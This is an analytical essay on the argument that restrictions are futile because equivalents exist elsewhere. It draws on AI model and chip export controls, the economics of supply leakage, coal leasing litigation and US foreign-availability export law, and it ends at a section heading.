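# "It is already available elsewhere": when the argument fails because restriction changes what others supply

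## What does the "already available elsewhere" argument claim?

The availability argument is that restricting something is pointless because people can get an equivalent from another source. Exporters raise it against export controls, which are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a license. Biologists raise it about dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also be used to cause harm, such as a study of what makes a virus spread more easily. In AI, a developer's ability to restrict a model depends on how the model is distributed. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can monitor its use or withdraw it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that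 anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyber attacks.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off foreign nationals from its newest hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the capability at issue was "widely available from other models (including OpenAI's GPT-5.5)". Immersive Labs, a security vendor, put the argument more bluntly in the title of its post *Fable 5 is back* (2026): "you can't export-control a capability that's already everywhere".

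Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Another source offers an equivalent of the restricted thing.
2. The people whom the restriction targets know of that source, and can get the equivalent and use it.
3. All this would still be so with the restriction in force.
4. So the restriction changes nothing.

The argument is valid, at least as far as the targets' access goes, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. A government or a scientist may still refuse to supply something simply to avoid taking part in what others do with it, a reason the argument does not address. In practice, people tend to state only the first premise, that someone else has the same thing, and leave the listener to infer the other two.

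### Equivalent to what, and available to whom?

US export regulations let exporters ask for relief from a control on the ground of "foreign availability", which means that buyers can obtain a comparable item outside the United States in sufficient quantity. Under the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an item of comparable quality must match the controlled one in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. An older chip may be a perfect substitute for a newer one in a washing machine but a poor one for training an AI model, so judging equivalence requires first specifying what use the restriction is meant to prevent.

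A dispute over AI chips shows that whether a product is "available" elsewhere can depend on both its quality and its quantity. In an April 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, defended selling AI chips to China by saying they were something "they can make themselves". His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, answered that the 910C, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei, had only a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that the Chinese simply use twice as many. He may be right, but then the question is whether enough chips can be made. At a third of the performance, a buyer needs three chips to replace each H200. Patel doubted that Chinese factories could make that many, and cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. Huang said that Huawei had shipped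 "millions".

In the same conversation, Huang insisted that models optimized for Nvidia's chips run worse on other hardware and that moving them takes a lot of work. Earlier he had told Patel that customers could count on Nvidia for a better generation of chips every year, in any quantity from a single graphics card up. These good reasons to buy from Nvidia are also reasons to think that a buyer cut off from it would lose something.

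In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) asked why AI companies would pay the premiums that bring Nvidia up to $120 billion a year in profit if they could do just as well by wiring together cheap older chips. This is a useful test, since buyers who pay extra for one source presumably do not regard the other as its equal. But Huang told Patel that Nvidia's chips are better because they are easier to program, and a difference in convenience can be worth billions to a commercial customer while mattering much less to a military program that will put up with inconvenience. A price premium therefore shows that buyers care about a difference, but one has to find out separately whether that difference bears on the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

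"Available" is also a loose term. An item can exist and be equal to the restricted one, yet a particular buyer may be unable to get it at a particular time. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6, its newest model in the summer of 2026, to vetted partners at the US government's request. The model existed, but it was unavailable to everyone else. Open-weight models raise a milder form of the problem, because anyone can download them for free but must pay for the computers needed to run a large one. A published laboratory method is useful only to readers with the equipment and skill to carry it out. The US regulations use the phrase "available-in-fact" to mark the distinction. An item qualifies if the country in question produces it or can obtain it from a third country. For countries that the controls do not mainly target, an item ordinarily does not qualify if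 the only way to get it is under a license from a government that cooperates with the United States in controlling it.

### The fixed-supply assumption

Anyone can check today whether another source has an equivalent and whether the relevant people can get it, for example by running the other model or buying the other chip. But if the restriction is not yet in force, this check can't settle whether the equivalent would still be available under it. If the restriction already exists, the check can't settle what would be available without it.

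People usually support the argument with evidence about the present, although it depends on what would happen under a restriction. Export law is a clear example. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign availability described*, the regulation that defines the term, a control on exports to an adversary country is "ineffective" when maintaining it "would not restrict the availability" of items that would significantly strengthen that country's military. Yet the supporting evidence that the eCFR lists for such a case consists of foreign manufacturers' catalogs, trade articles, photographs, eyewitness depositions and "other credible evidence". A catalog shows what a foreign factory offers this year, while its American competitor is still in the market, and not what it would offer, or at what price, after the competitor had left.

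Let R be the value of the restricted thing to the people whom the restriction targets, for the use that the restriction is meant to prevent. Let A₀ be the value to them of the best alternative elsewhere without the restriction, and A₁ its value with the restriction. The restriction leaves these people with A₁ instead of the better of R and A₀. If the alternative is a true equivalent, A₀ is at least as large as R, so the restriction reduces the value available to them by A₀ − A₁. The catalogs and the model tests show that A₀ is large, but that cannot establish that A₁ equals A₀, as it must for the reduction to be zero.

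The argument rests on the fixed-supply assumption, the usually unstated premise that what others supply would be the same with or without the restriction. "Supply" here means what others stand ready to provide, which can be more than they currently sell. Suppose a country's companies buy 100,000 chips a year from an American firm and 100,000 equally good ones from a local firm. If a ban removes the American chips and the local firm goes on selling 100,000, the country has lost half its chips. The ban changes nothing only if the local firm could already have supplied the other 100,000 on the same terms before the ban. This condition is easier to meet for software and published findings, because one copy can serve any number of users.

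Over a short period, it is often reasonable to assume that other suppliers will keep offering what they offer now. When Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5, that model was on the market and, as Fortune (2026) reported, under no similar export control. There was little reason to think it would be withdrawn during the eighteen days the order against Anthropic lasted. The assumption becomes less safe the longer a restriction runs and the more of the market it covers, because other suppliers may offer more, less, a worse version, or the same thing later. The limit on GPT-5.6 is a small example, since the government that had restricted Anthropic was also pressuring the company whose older model Anthropic had named as the alternative.

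The export regulations seem to account for this difficulty. A president may keep a control in place on national security grounds despite foreign availability, but must then actively pursue negotiations with the governments of the source countries to eliminate that availability. This duty makes sense only if the supply elsewhere can change.

### No effect, backfire and cost

People who argue that a restriction is futile often also argue that it backfires and costs too much. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made all three arguments at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, when he called the US chip controls "a failure". He argued that they were futile because Chinese researchers who lack Nvidia chips "will use their own", and that they had backfired by giving Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". On costs, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the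 sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports a $5.5 billion charge on Nvidia's inventory and, by Huang's account, a fall in the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the first two claims their standard names in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of the arguments that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*, the futility thesis is that attempts at change will "fail to 'make a dent'", and the perversity thesis is that they worsen the condition they were supposed to remedy. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), an early version of the book's opening chapter, notes that different critics generally make the two arguments, because it is difficult to argue both that a measure will be sharply counterproductive and that it will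 have no effect at all.

The controls cannot both have no effect and backfire on the same outcome, such as the computing power that Chinese AI developers have in 2028. In the notation above, no effect means that A₁ equals A₀, while backfire means that A₁ is larger than A₀.

Critics still combine the futility and perversity claims. The New York Review of Books, in a review of Hirschman's work, noted that opponents of gun control contend both that it would increase violence and that it would have essentially no effect on the number of lives saved. A reviewer in the magazine Chronicles doubted that there is much of a contradiction in practice. Hirschman's example had been welfare spending, which can distort the decisions of the poor only if it reaches them, whereas under the futility thesis the money goes elsewhere. The reviewer has a point, since some of the money may go astray while the rest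 does harm. A restriction can likewise have no effect on one group and a perverse effect on another, or no effect this year and a perverse one in ten years' time. Huang's remarks are consistent if they mean that Chinese developers can get by for now and that China's chip industry will be stronger later. But each claim then needs its own outcome, date and evidence. Even the claim about the present is weaker than it sounds. *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (Vaid, 2025) reports that Huang also said in Taipei that companies cut off from Nvidia would use the "second best" option, which is not an equivalent one.

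More damagingly for anyone who makes both claims, backfire contradicts the assumption that supply is fixed. If the controls spurred Chinese firms to develop chips faster, then supply elsewhere changed in response to the restriction. The same applies to the warning, relayed from CNBC in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026), that Washington's measures against American AI developers could give Chinese rivals an advantage. The warning may well be right, but anyone who believes it can no longer treat a list of today's Chinese models as proof that the measures do nothing, and has no obvious reason to rule out that a restriction might reduce supply elsewhere.

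The complaint about cost differs from both, because a restriction can work exactly as intended and still cost more than it is worth. Hirschman treated this as a separate, more moderate objection, and thought it persuades fewer people because it requires a difficult comparison of unlike costs and benefits. A critic who argues futility can skip that comparison, because if the benefit is zero, any cost is too high. I suspect this is partly why the argument is popular with people whose real complaint is about cost.

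The claim of futility can still be true. Hirschman observed that any group out of power, including progressives, can use the same arguments, and some of the arguments he catalogs in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* fit the facts. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), an article on the same theses, found them "sometimes supported by the evidence" and often "evidence-free speculations".

### When the argument is sound

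The availability argument succeeds when the other source is equivalent, independent, abundant and already used by the relevant people. The source must be equivalent for the use that the restriction is meant to prevent. An independent source does not rely on the restricted thing and would not follow the restriction, whether under pressure or by choice. An abundant source can serve everyone who would switch to it, without a long wait or a steep rise in price. Existing use is the best evidence of real access, since people who already rely on a source have found it, paid for it and learned to work with it.

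Copyable goods, such as software, published findings and model weights, cost almost nothing to reproduce once a copy is public, and they come closest to meeting all these conditions. Suppose the people who would use a model for some harmful purpose downloaded an open-weight model last year and now run it on their own machines. If a developer withholds another model that is no better for that purpose, they lose nothing, and no supplier can later take their copies away.

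The argument may be sound when it refers to a Chinese model that people have already downloaded, but anyone who points to the stronger one expected next spring is assuming that Beijing will allow its release. Start-ups and research institutions around the world have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed new export controls on AI. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the Chinese government is not shutting off the outflow but "is making clear that it can".

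## How can a restriction change what others supply?

Beijing may cut off access to Chinese AI models regardless of what Washington does. But a restriction can itself change what others supply. Three of its effects on supply make it more effective than a list of today's alternatives would suggest, and three make it less effective.

When buyers lose one supplier, they turn to the others. If the others have no spare capacity, prices rise and some buyers go without, which makes the restriction more effective. For example, if a ban leaves a country's phone makers with only one chip factory to buy from, and that factory already runs day and night, they can only bid against each other for the same chips.

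Other suppliers may also join the restriction, whether by treaty, under pressure or because they share the same worry. When they do, buyers lose alternatives they had been counting on. OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 is an example.

A restriction can also shrink supply elsewhere if that supply depends on the restricted item. When a foreign aircraft maker buys its engines from the restricting country, cutting off the engines reduces the supply of its aircraft, even if it had seemed like an independent source. Its aircraft are derived supply, as are AI models that a rival builds by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

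A restriction can also have the opposite effect and bring in new suppliers. A firm that could never have competed with the market leader may do well once the law keeps the leader out. Its products are then induced supply, meaning supply that exists, or arrives sooner, because of the restriction. Opponents of US export controls on encryption warned of this when they said foreign software firms would take business from US firms.

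Buyers also search harder for alternatives. A factory manager who has bought a solvent from the same company for twenty years has little reason to know who else makes it. If the company stops selling, the manager will call other suppliers, try a lower grade or redesign the process to use less. This weakens the restriction even if no supplier expands.

Lastly, a restriction can show others that the restricted thing is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took their silence as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too.

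Several of these effects can occur at once. A single rise in price can leave some buyers without the good but also encourage other suppliers to produce more. For goods with a market price, there is a simple way to work out the net effect.

### The replacement share

The replacement share, which economists usually call leakage, is the fraction of a cut in supply that other suppliers make up. The Ivey Energy Centre, a Canadian research group, describes how this happens when owners agree to leave oil and gas in the ground. Prices rise, which makes it profitable to extract fuel that was previously too expensive to extract, and this new supply offsets part of the cut.

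The size of that part depends on four quantities. Let Q be total consumption and q the output of the other suppliers. Let s, the price elasticity of supply, be the percentage by which those suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. Let d, the size of the price elasticity of demand, be the percentage by which buyers cut consumption in response to the same rise.

Suppose a restriction removes a small amount x from the market, and the price rises by a fraction g as a result. The other suppliers then add s·q·g units, and buyers give up d·Q·g units. Together these have to account for everything that went missing:

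x = s·q·g + d·Q·g

Dividing the other suppliers' addition, s·q·g, by the whole cut gives their share of it, and g drops out:

replacement share = s·q / (s·q + d·Q)

Take a market that consumes 100 units, of which other suppliers produce 90. Suppose a 1 percent rise in price leads those suppliers to produce 1 percent more (s = 1) and buyers to consume 0.5 percent less (d = 0.5). The replacement share, which is the fraction of a cut that other suppliers make up, is then 90 / (90 + 50), or about 0.64. A cut of 10 units raises the price by about 7 percent, so other suppliers add about 6.4 units and consumption falls by about 3.6.

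So a critic can be right that others would make up most of the cut, even though the cut lowers consumption, as a supporter would say. The critic can say that the restriction changes nothing only if the share is 1. That requires either that d is zero, so buyers pay whatever it takes rather than use any less, or that s is infinite, so other suppliers will produce any extra amount without a higher price. A local chip firm would have to meet the second condition to replace banned American chips "on the same terms".

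The share can still come close to 1. If s is 5 and d is 0.1, it is 0.98, and the critic would be right for most purposes. The share also depends on who is restricting supply, so a policy that is nearly useless for a minor supplier can be quite effective for a dominant one. If other suppliers produce only 10 of the 100 units, and s and d are 1 and 0.5 as before, they replace 17 percent of a small cut.

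Any figure of this kind has two limits. The buyers who give up the 3.6 units are the ones least willing to pay, who may not be the people the restriction targets. For example, an army that wants chips for missiles can outbid a maker of washing machines. A ban on sales to one country also may not reduce world output at all, since the restricted supplier can sell to the customers its rivals drop in order to supply that country.

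The formula also assumes that the restriction doesn't change how much other suppliers would produce at a given price. A rival that joins the restriction, or loses an input it used to import, will produce less at any given price, and the formula then overstates how easily the lost supply is replaced. A rival that wins a government subsidy because of the restriction will produce more at any given price. Total supply can end up larger than before only if rivals increase production in this way, because the share in the formula never exceeds 1.

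Total harm can rise even while the quantity falls. With a replacement share of 0.64, it rises if each replacement unit does more than about 1.6 times the harm of the unit it replaces. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes an extreme case. Bitcoin's software issues new coins on a fixed schedule, so the number of coins does not fall when a government shuts some miners out. Miners elsewhere earn the coins instead, so a ban in a place with clean electricity can raise the world's carbon emissions if those miners use dirtier power.

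### An unbuilt pipeline

Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, used real numbers to do this kind of calculation for a proposed pipeline that would carry oil from the Canadian oil sands into the United States. A pipeline may add supply, which would have the opposite effects to a restriction. Extra oil lowers the world price, so other producers cut back and consumers burn more.

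The two researchers estimated that each additional barrel from the oil sands would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, as Davis (2014) reports in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*. Their central assumptions were a supply elasticity of 0.13 and a demand elasticity of 0.2 in absolute value. The pipeline would carry less than 1 percent of the world's oil, so q nearly equals Q, and the formula gives a share of 0.13 / 0.33, or about 0.4. Other producers would therefore cut output by about 0.4 barrels for each new barrel, and consumption would rise by the remaining 0.6.

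This estimate comes from a simple model and varies considerably with the assumptions. The energy analyst Michael Levi objected that the supply elasticity depends heavily on the assumed oil price. Lazarus and Erickson (2014) accepted in their reply, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, that the estimates are uncertain. Their central case assumed oil at $101 a barrel. They calculated that at $65 to $75, the supply elasticity would be about 0.85, and their highest estimate of the pipeline's effect would fall from 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year to 54 million.

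But the US State Department had found that at those lower prices the pipeline could have a substantial effect on oil sands production, possibly larger than the pipeline's own capacity. So in the scenario where other oil producers offset most of the new supply, the pipeline also matters a lot to how much the oil sands produce.

The low end of the range was zero, because the same oil might reach the market by train if nobody built the pipeline. The economist Andrew Leach assumed that rail could fully replace the pipeline and concluded that the pipeline would have almost no effect. Lazarus and Erickson pointed out that this conclusion followed from his assumption, with little need for a model. They thought the pipeline was unlikely to leave production unchanged, and equally unlikely to raise it by exactly the pipeline's capacity of 830,000 barrels a day. Lazarus told Davis that the link between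 the pipeline and oil sands output was "a speculative question".

The State Department estimated a range of 1 to 27 million tonnes. It allowed for some uncertainty about the pipeline but left out the effect of extra oil on world prices, which amounts to assuming that other producers would cut their output by one barrel for every barrel added.

Cutting supply can have an effect even in a world market with many sellers. Prest (2022), in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, modeled a ban on new oil and gas leases on US federal land. Even after allowing for leakage, the ban would cut emissions by about a quarter of the amount the government originally projected for the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era program to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. It would also cost $5 billion a year in lost royalties, so someone might reasonably oppose the ban without believing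 it futile.

The same economist found that cutting demand along with supply can reduce leakage. According to Resources for the Future's *For Policies That Target Oil Demand and Supply*, the combination could lower emissions without raising prices. If prices don't rise, producers elsewhere have no new reason to expand.

### Coal that someone else would mine

US agencies leasing public land for coal mining have often assumed full replacement, meaning that if companies do not mine the coal on federal land, they will mine the same amount elsewhere. E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* calls this a recurring argument. It matters legally because the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires agencies to assess a project's environmental effects before approving it and to compare them with the effects of doing nothing.

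The clearest legal test of the assumption is the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The Bureau, which manages federal land, had approved four coal leases to keep two Wyoming mines operating longer. Together the mines were to produce 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of all US coal, and burning it would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 6 percent of US emissions in 2008. The Bureau concluded that refusing the leases would probably not reduce emissions, because "multiple other sources of coal" could meet the demand.

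The appeals court rejected this reasoning on two grounds. The Bureau had offered no evidence that other mines could fill a gap of 230 million tons easily or at a comparable price. The assumption of full replacement was also "irrational" in itself, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. The Bureau had written that replacement coal would cost more. At a higher price, full replacement would happen only if power companies burned just as much coal as before, which is the case of d equal to zero.

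A government forecast the Bureau had relied on showed otherwise. In a scenario where coal cost 52 percent more in 2030, the country used 16 percent less of it, or roughly 0.3 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price. The remaining mines produced about four-fifths of the country's coal. Under the formula, they would have to raise output by about 7 percent for every 1 percent rise in price to replace even 95 percent of the missing fifth.

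The Bureau answered that growing demand for electricity would outweigh any effect of price. But demand would grow with or without the leases, and the question was whether the country would burn less coal without the leases than with them.

The Tenth Circuit's ruling was fairly narrow. It did not estimate how much coal other mines would supply, did not require the Bureau to use an economic model, and left the existing leases in place. Wyoming made a better argument on appeal, that replacement coal would come from nearby mines with the same low costs. If those mines could expand enough, supply would be very elastic. But the Bureau had never made that argument when it approved the leases, and had suggested the coal would come from other regions.

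The Supreme Court has since given agencies more freedom to leave such matters out. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The Court held that the railway's regulator did not have to study the effects of extra drilling at one end or extra refining at the other. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency need not analyze the effects of upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place or outside its control. Courts must also give agencies substantial deference.

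An agency reviewing a railway or a pipeline may therefore never have to ask how much oil would reach the market without the project. The ruling's effect on coal leases is less clear, because the Bureau decides whether a company may mine federal coal but not whether a power station may burn it. The Supreme Court still requires an agency's final decision to be "reasonable and reasonably explained", so an agency that justifies its decision by claiming full replacement would presumably have to defend that claim, though before more lenient judges. The ruling changes what agencies must study under NEPA and does not affect how coal or oil markets respond to a cut.

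### Behavior measured under other conditions

After losing in 2017, the Bureau of Land Management tried to supply the missing evidence in its *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018), a draft for public comment. The draft noted that the two mines had about ten years of coal left when the Bureau considered the leases, so other producers and the power companies would have had that long to adjust. Many mines were also running below capacity. The Bureau's figures imply about 200 million tons a year of unused capacity nationwide in 2008, somewhat less than the 230 million it needed, although ten years is long enough to open new mines.

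The draft also cited studies in which coal use barely responded to price. Existing coal plants could not easily switch to another fuel, and a 2008 government report had judged that converting them to natural gas was unlikely. This is the right kind of evidence, because a weak response of demand to price (a small d) moves the replacement share toward 1.

But according to the same document, coal generated 30 percent of US electricity in 2017, compared with about 47 percent in the forecast available in 2010. A shale boom had made natural gas cheap, and power companies could use more of it without converting their coal plants. They ran partly idle gas plants more and built new ones. The older studies may have measured behavior correctly when gas was expensive, but they were a poor guide once it became cheap.

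The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Governments were using statistical models of past behavior to predict the effects of new economic policies. Lucas objected that people's behavior depends partly on the policies they expect, so a pattern measured under one policy may not hold under another. For example, unemployment may be low in years when inflation is unexpectedly high. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs may not appear.

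The critique applies to s and d. Suppose an analyst measures how a chip maker responded when a flood closed a competitor's factory for two months. The chip maker probably added shifts, but it had no reason to build a new factory, because the competitor would soon be back. It might well build one under a ban it expects to last ten years. An elasticity measured from brief shortages will then understate how much of the supply cut by the ban the chip maker eventually replaces.

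Past measurements can also overstate how much other suppliers will expand. A company may have expanded readily in the past because it expected to go on selling freely. It will be more cautious if it thinks its own government is about to join the restriction, or that the restricting government will soon relent and let the market leader back in. Past measurements are still useful, especially for a restriction much like earlier ones, but an analyst who uses them needs to check what suppliers expected at the time. How replacement builds up over the years is a separate question that also matters for judging whether a restriction is futile.

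### Goods that anyone can copy

Elasticities hardly matter for goods that can be copied. Once a usable copy is public, any number of people can switch to it without raising its price, so it fully replaces the restricted supply for everyone who can use it.

The effect of a restriction then depends on whether and when a first public copy appears. If an equivalent would appear in March with the original released, but not until the following March with it withheld, the restriction gains a year. It gains nothing if someone has already published an equivalent.

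Partial cooperation among suppliers limits access to models much less than access to chips. If nine of ten chip makers join a restriction, the tenth can serve only some of the buyers they leave behind, whereas one laboratory can supply the whole world with a model that nine others withhold. Suppose each of ten laboratories independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing an equivalent model in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 percent, and it falls to 41 percent if five of them agree not to publish. In practice the chances are probably not independent, since laboratories watch each other and a release by one may encourage the rest.

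The mechanisms that change supply also work differently here. There is no shortage to provide protection. The advertising effect of a restriction is more dangerous, since only one capable group needs to notice it and act. If someone steals or leaks the restricted thing even once, it can itself become the substitute.

AI models fall on both sides of this divide. A hosted model is closer to a priced good because every answer uses the developer's computers, and the developer may run short of capacity if a rival's customers suddenly switch to it. An open-weight model can be copied without limit, though a surge in demand to run it can raise the price of renting chips.

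## How does export control law test for foreign availability?

US export law lets an exporter formally claim that an item is already available elsewhere, and the government must investigate and answer the claim. The United States and its allies began restricting sales of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc in 1949, through an informal committee called CoCom. Until the 1970s, US officials could control an item no matter who else sold it. Congress changed that with *Public Law 95-52* (1977) and set out a fuller rule in the *Export Administration Act of 1979* and its later amendments.

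The Act barred the president from imposing a new control on goods that were freely available from foreign sources in sufficient quantity and quality to make the control ineffective. The president could still impose the control if its absence would harm national security or foreign policy. The Act also required the Commerce Department to keep reviewing goods already under national security controls, and to stop requiring licenses for those that adversaries could get elsewhere.

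Current foreign sales are better evidence for reviewing an old control than for deciding on a new one, because they already reflect the old control's effects. They show whether the control still keeps anything from buyers, but not whether it helped create the foreign supply or whether that supply will last.

Congress was especially wary of unilateral controls, which only the United States imposes. A later amendment made these controls expire after six months unless Commerce had found that no foreign equivalent was available or the president was negotiating with other countries to impose them too.

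### Filing a claim

The procedure is in Part 768 of the export regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. It covers only national security controls and excludes most encryption products. Anyone may ask at any time for decontrol, the removal of an item's license requirement. If BIS refuses a license, the exporter has 90 days to argue that the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Technical advisory committees, made up of industry and government experts, can also certify that an item is available to an adversary, and Commerce can open a case on its own initiative.

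Once BIS opens a case on an outside claim, Commerce must decide within four months and publish the result within five. For a committee's certification, it has 90 days. Under the 1979 Act, if Commerce missed the publication deadline for an exporter's claim, it could no longer require a license for the goods.

For a claim to succeed, the item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality. Evidence of availability in fact can include sales receipts, shipping papers or a letter from a foreign official confirming that the government will not block the sale. To show comparable quality, a claimant might submit a sample, an independent laboratory's comparison or proof that the foreign and US products are interchangeable.

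The requirement that the source be non-US partly checks for derived supply, because claimants should state how much the foreign product relies on American technology and list its US-controlled parts. In practice the check was lenient. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1988) that Commerce essentially assumed a product was foreign unless there was clear evidence of controlled US components.

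For an adversary country, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not add significantly to its military strength. Foreign suppliers therefore don't have to replace everything the United States withholds. A replacement share of 0.3 could be enough if the army is supplied first. Officials can consider foreign suppliers' spare capacity and inventories as well as their current sales. But the criteria don't require officials to estimate what foreign firms would build because their American competitors are absent.

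The 1979 Act did include one conditional test. Commerce had to approve an individual license if the goods "will, if the license is denied, be available in fact" to the buyer from another source. For a single shipment, the result will seldom differ from whether the goods are available now, since one refusal hardly affects the market. Foreign suppliers have far more reason to respond when a whole category of goods is restricted, but the test for a category was only whether the goods "are available in fact".

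### The 1989 decision on desktop computers

By the summer of 1989, US departments had spent 18 months reviewing whether to let companies sell desktop computers freely to the Soviet bloc. The Defense Department repeatedly argued against it, and any policy change through that review needed its approval. As the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported, the Commerce Department avoided the need for that approval by issuing a finding of foreign availability. The law required Commerce to consult Defense on such a finding but not to get its agreement.

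Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced the decision on July 18. According to *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, an article in Physics Today, Mosbacher said that 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom sold computers of this type. The Soviet bloc had already obtained machines from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China, and Czechoslovakia and Hungary were assembling some of their own.

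The next day Defense Secretary Richard Cheney told reporters that the decision would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess". His claim is hard to reconcile with Mosbacher's finding, which implied that Soviet forces could already get as many such machines as they needed. President George H. W. Bush supported Mosbacher.

CoCom then reviewed the change because its members controlled computers jointly. Lachica (1989), in *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold*, reported that some European governments wanted to go much further. The final order was a compromise that took effect on August 15 and added laptops and a more powerful IBM model, the PS/2 Model 50. It decontrolled computers with up to 39 megabits (about 5 megabytes) of main storage and 1,320 megabits in total.

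The order kept controls on some desktop computers. Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* noted that the fastest machines, such as IBM models with Intel's 80386 processor, remained under strict control. Certain graphics workstations also remained under strict control, even those no more powerful than the computers on the free list. Exporters had to ship complete systems, because buyers might use separate components for non-civilian purposes.

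Mosbacher had a strong case on most of the points that make an availability argument sound. There were many sellers outside CoCom, and the Soviet bloc was already buying from them. It is less certain that these sellers were independent, because the IBM machines in question used Intel processors, and many of the clones presumably did too. The 70 vendors may therefore have relied on far fewer sources of chips. Mosbacher also wanted to help a competitive American industry export, and thought that dropping pointless restrictions would strengthen the rest of the control system.

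### Keeping a control and negotiating

If Bush had agreed with Cheney, he could have used a "national security override" to keep the control while negotiating with the source countries. Under the regulations in the eCFR, an override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the license requirement. If a country agrees to cut off the supply, BIS stops requiring licenses for exports of the item there, which gives that country a reason to cooperate.

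The four criteria measure current foreign supply, while an override gives the president up to eighteen months to change it. In the 1979 Act, Congress called for eliminating foreign availability "through negotiations and other appropriate means whenever possible". It also told presidents to start talks promptly when they had reason to believe that goods "may become available" and that talks could prevent it. But the criteria don't include an estimate of whether talks would succeed, a question that comes up only after Commerce has found availability and someone proposes an override.

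Even allied governments can be difficult to persuade. In 1988 a British company signed a $450 million contract to build a factory in Soviet Armenia that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year. US officials suggested lowering the computers' quality, then asked Britain to submit the deal to CoCom. The AIP article reports that the British refused both requests, insisting that the technology was harmless. Ending the foreign supply of the desktop computers on Mosbacher's list would have meant persuading eleven governments.

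Presidents were not always willing to use overrides. According to the GAO report, the Defense Department recommended overrides for four items in 1987, and President Reagan declined three of them, for precision grinding machines, chip-wiring machines and 16-bit microcomputers.

### Thirty-five assessments, then very few

Commerce had opened 35 formal assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. Two led to decontrol, one for saws that cut silicon wafers and the other for a type of infrared laser detector. In three others, Commerce concluded that existing rules did not require a license, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability. Later that year it found foreign availability in several more cases.

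The procedure has since become rare. An older BIS page, *Office of Technology Evaluation*, lists only one assessment. It began in 2014 and concerned plasma etching equipment, which carves circuit patterns into silicon wafers. SEMI, a trade association of chip equipment makers, claimed that China had a comparable tool. BIS opened the case with its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), which covered tools for making features of 65 nanometers or less. Its officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese tool. In February 2015, Commerce found that all four criteria were met (Federal Register, 2015).

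BIS could hardly negotiate the supply away, since it came from China, the country the control targeted. Instead, BIS sent the State Department a proposal to end the control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that succeeded CoCom. That May, a Federal Register notice made the equipment eligible for a license exception for civilian users. Military buyers still needed a license, even though the finding implied that Chinese suppliers could already meet China's military needs. BIS was presumably reluctant to go further while the other Wassenaar members kept their controls.

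Congress repealed the 1979 Act's export control provisions in 2018, but Part 768 remains in force because the 2018 law preserved existing regulations until the government changes them. Part 768 was still in the federal regulations in June 2026, citing the repealed Act as its authority, and BIS still invites claims on its *Foreign Availability Assessments* page. BIS could rewrite Part 768's deadlines and duty to negotiate, since the Act no longer requires them. The penalty for missing a deadline and the six-month limit on unilateral controls were in the Act itself and ended with it. Part 768's outdated list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies.

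### What replaced the 1979 Act

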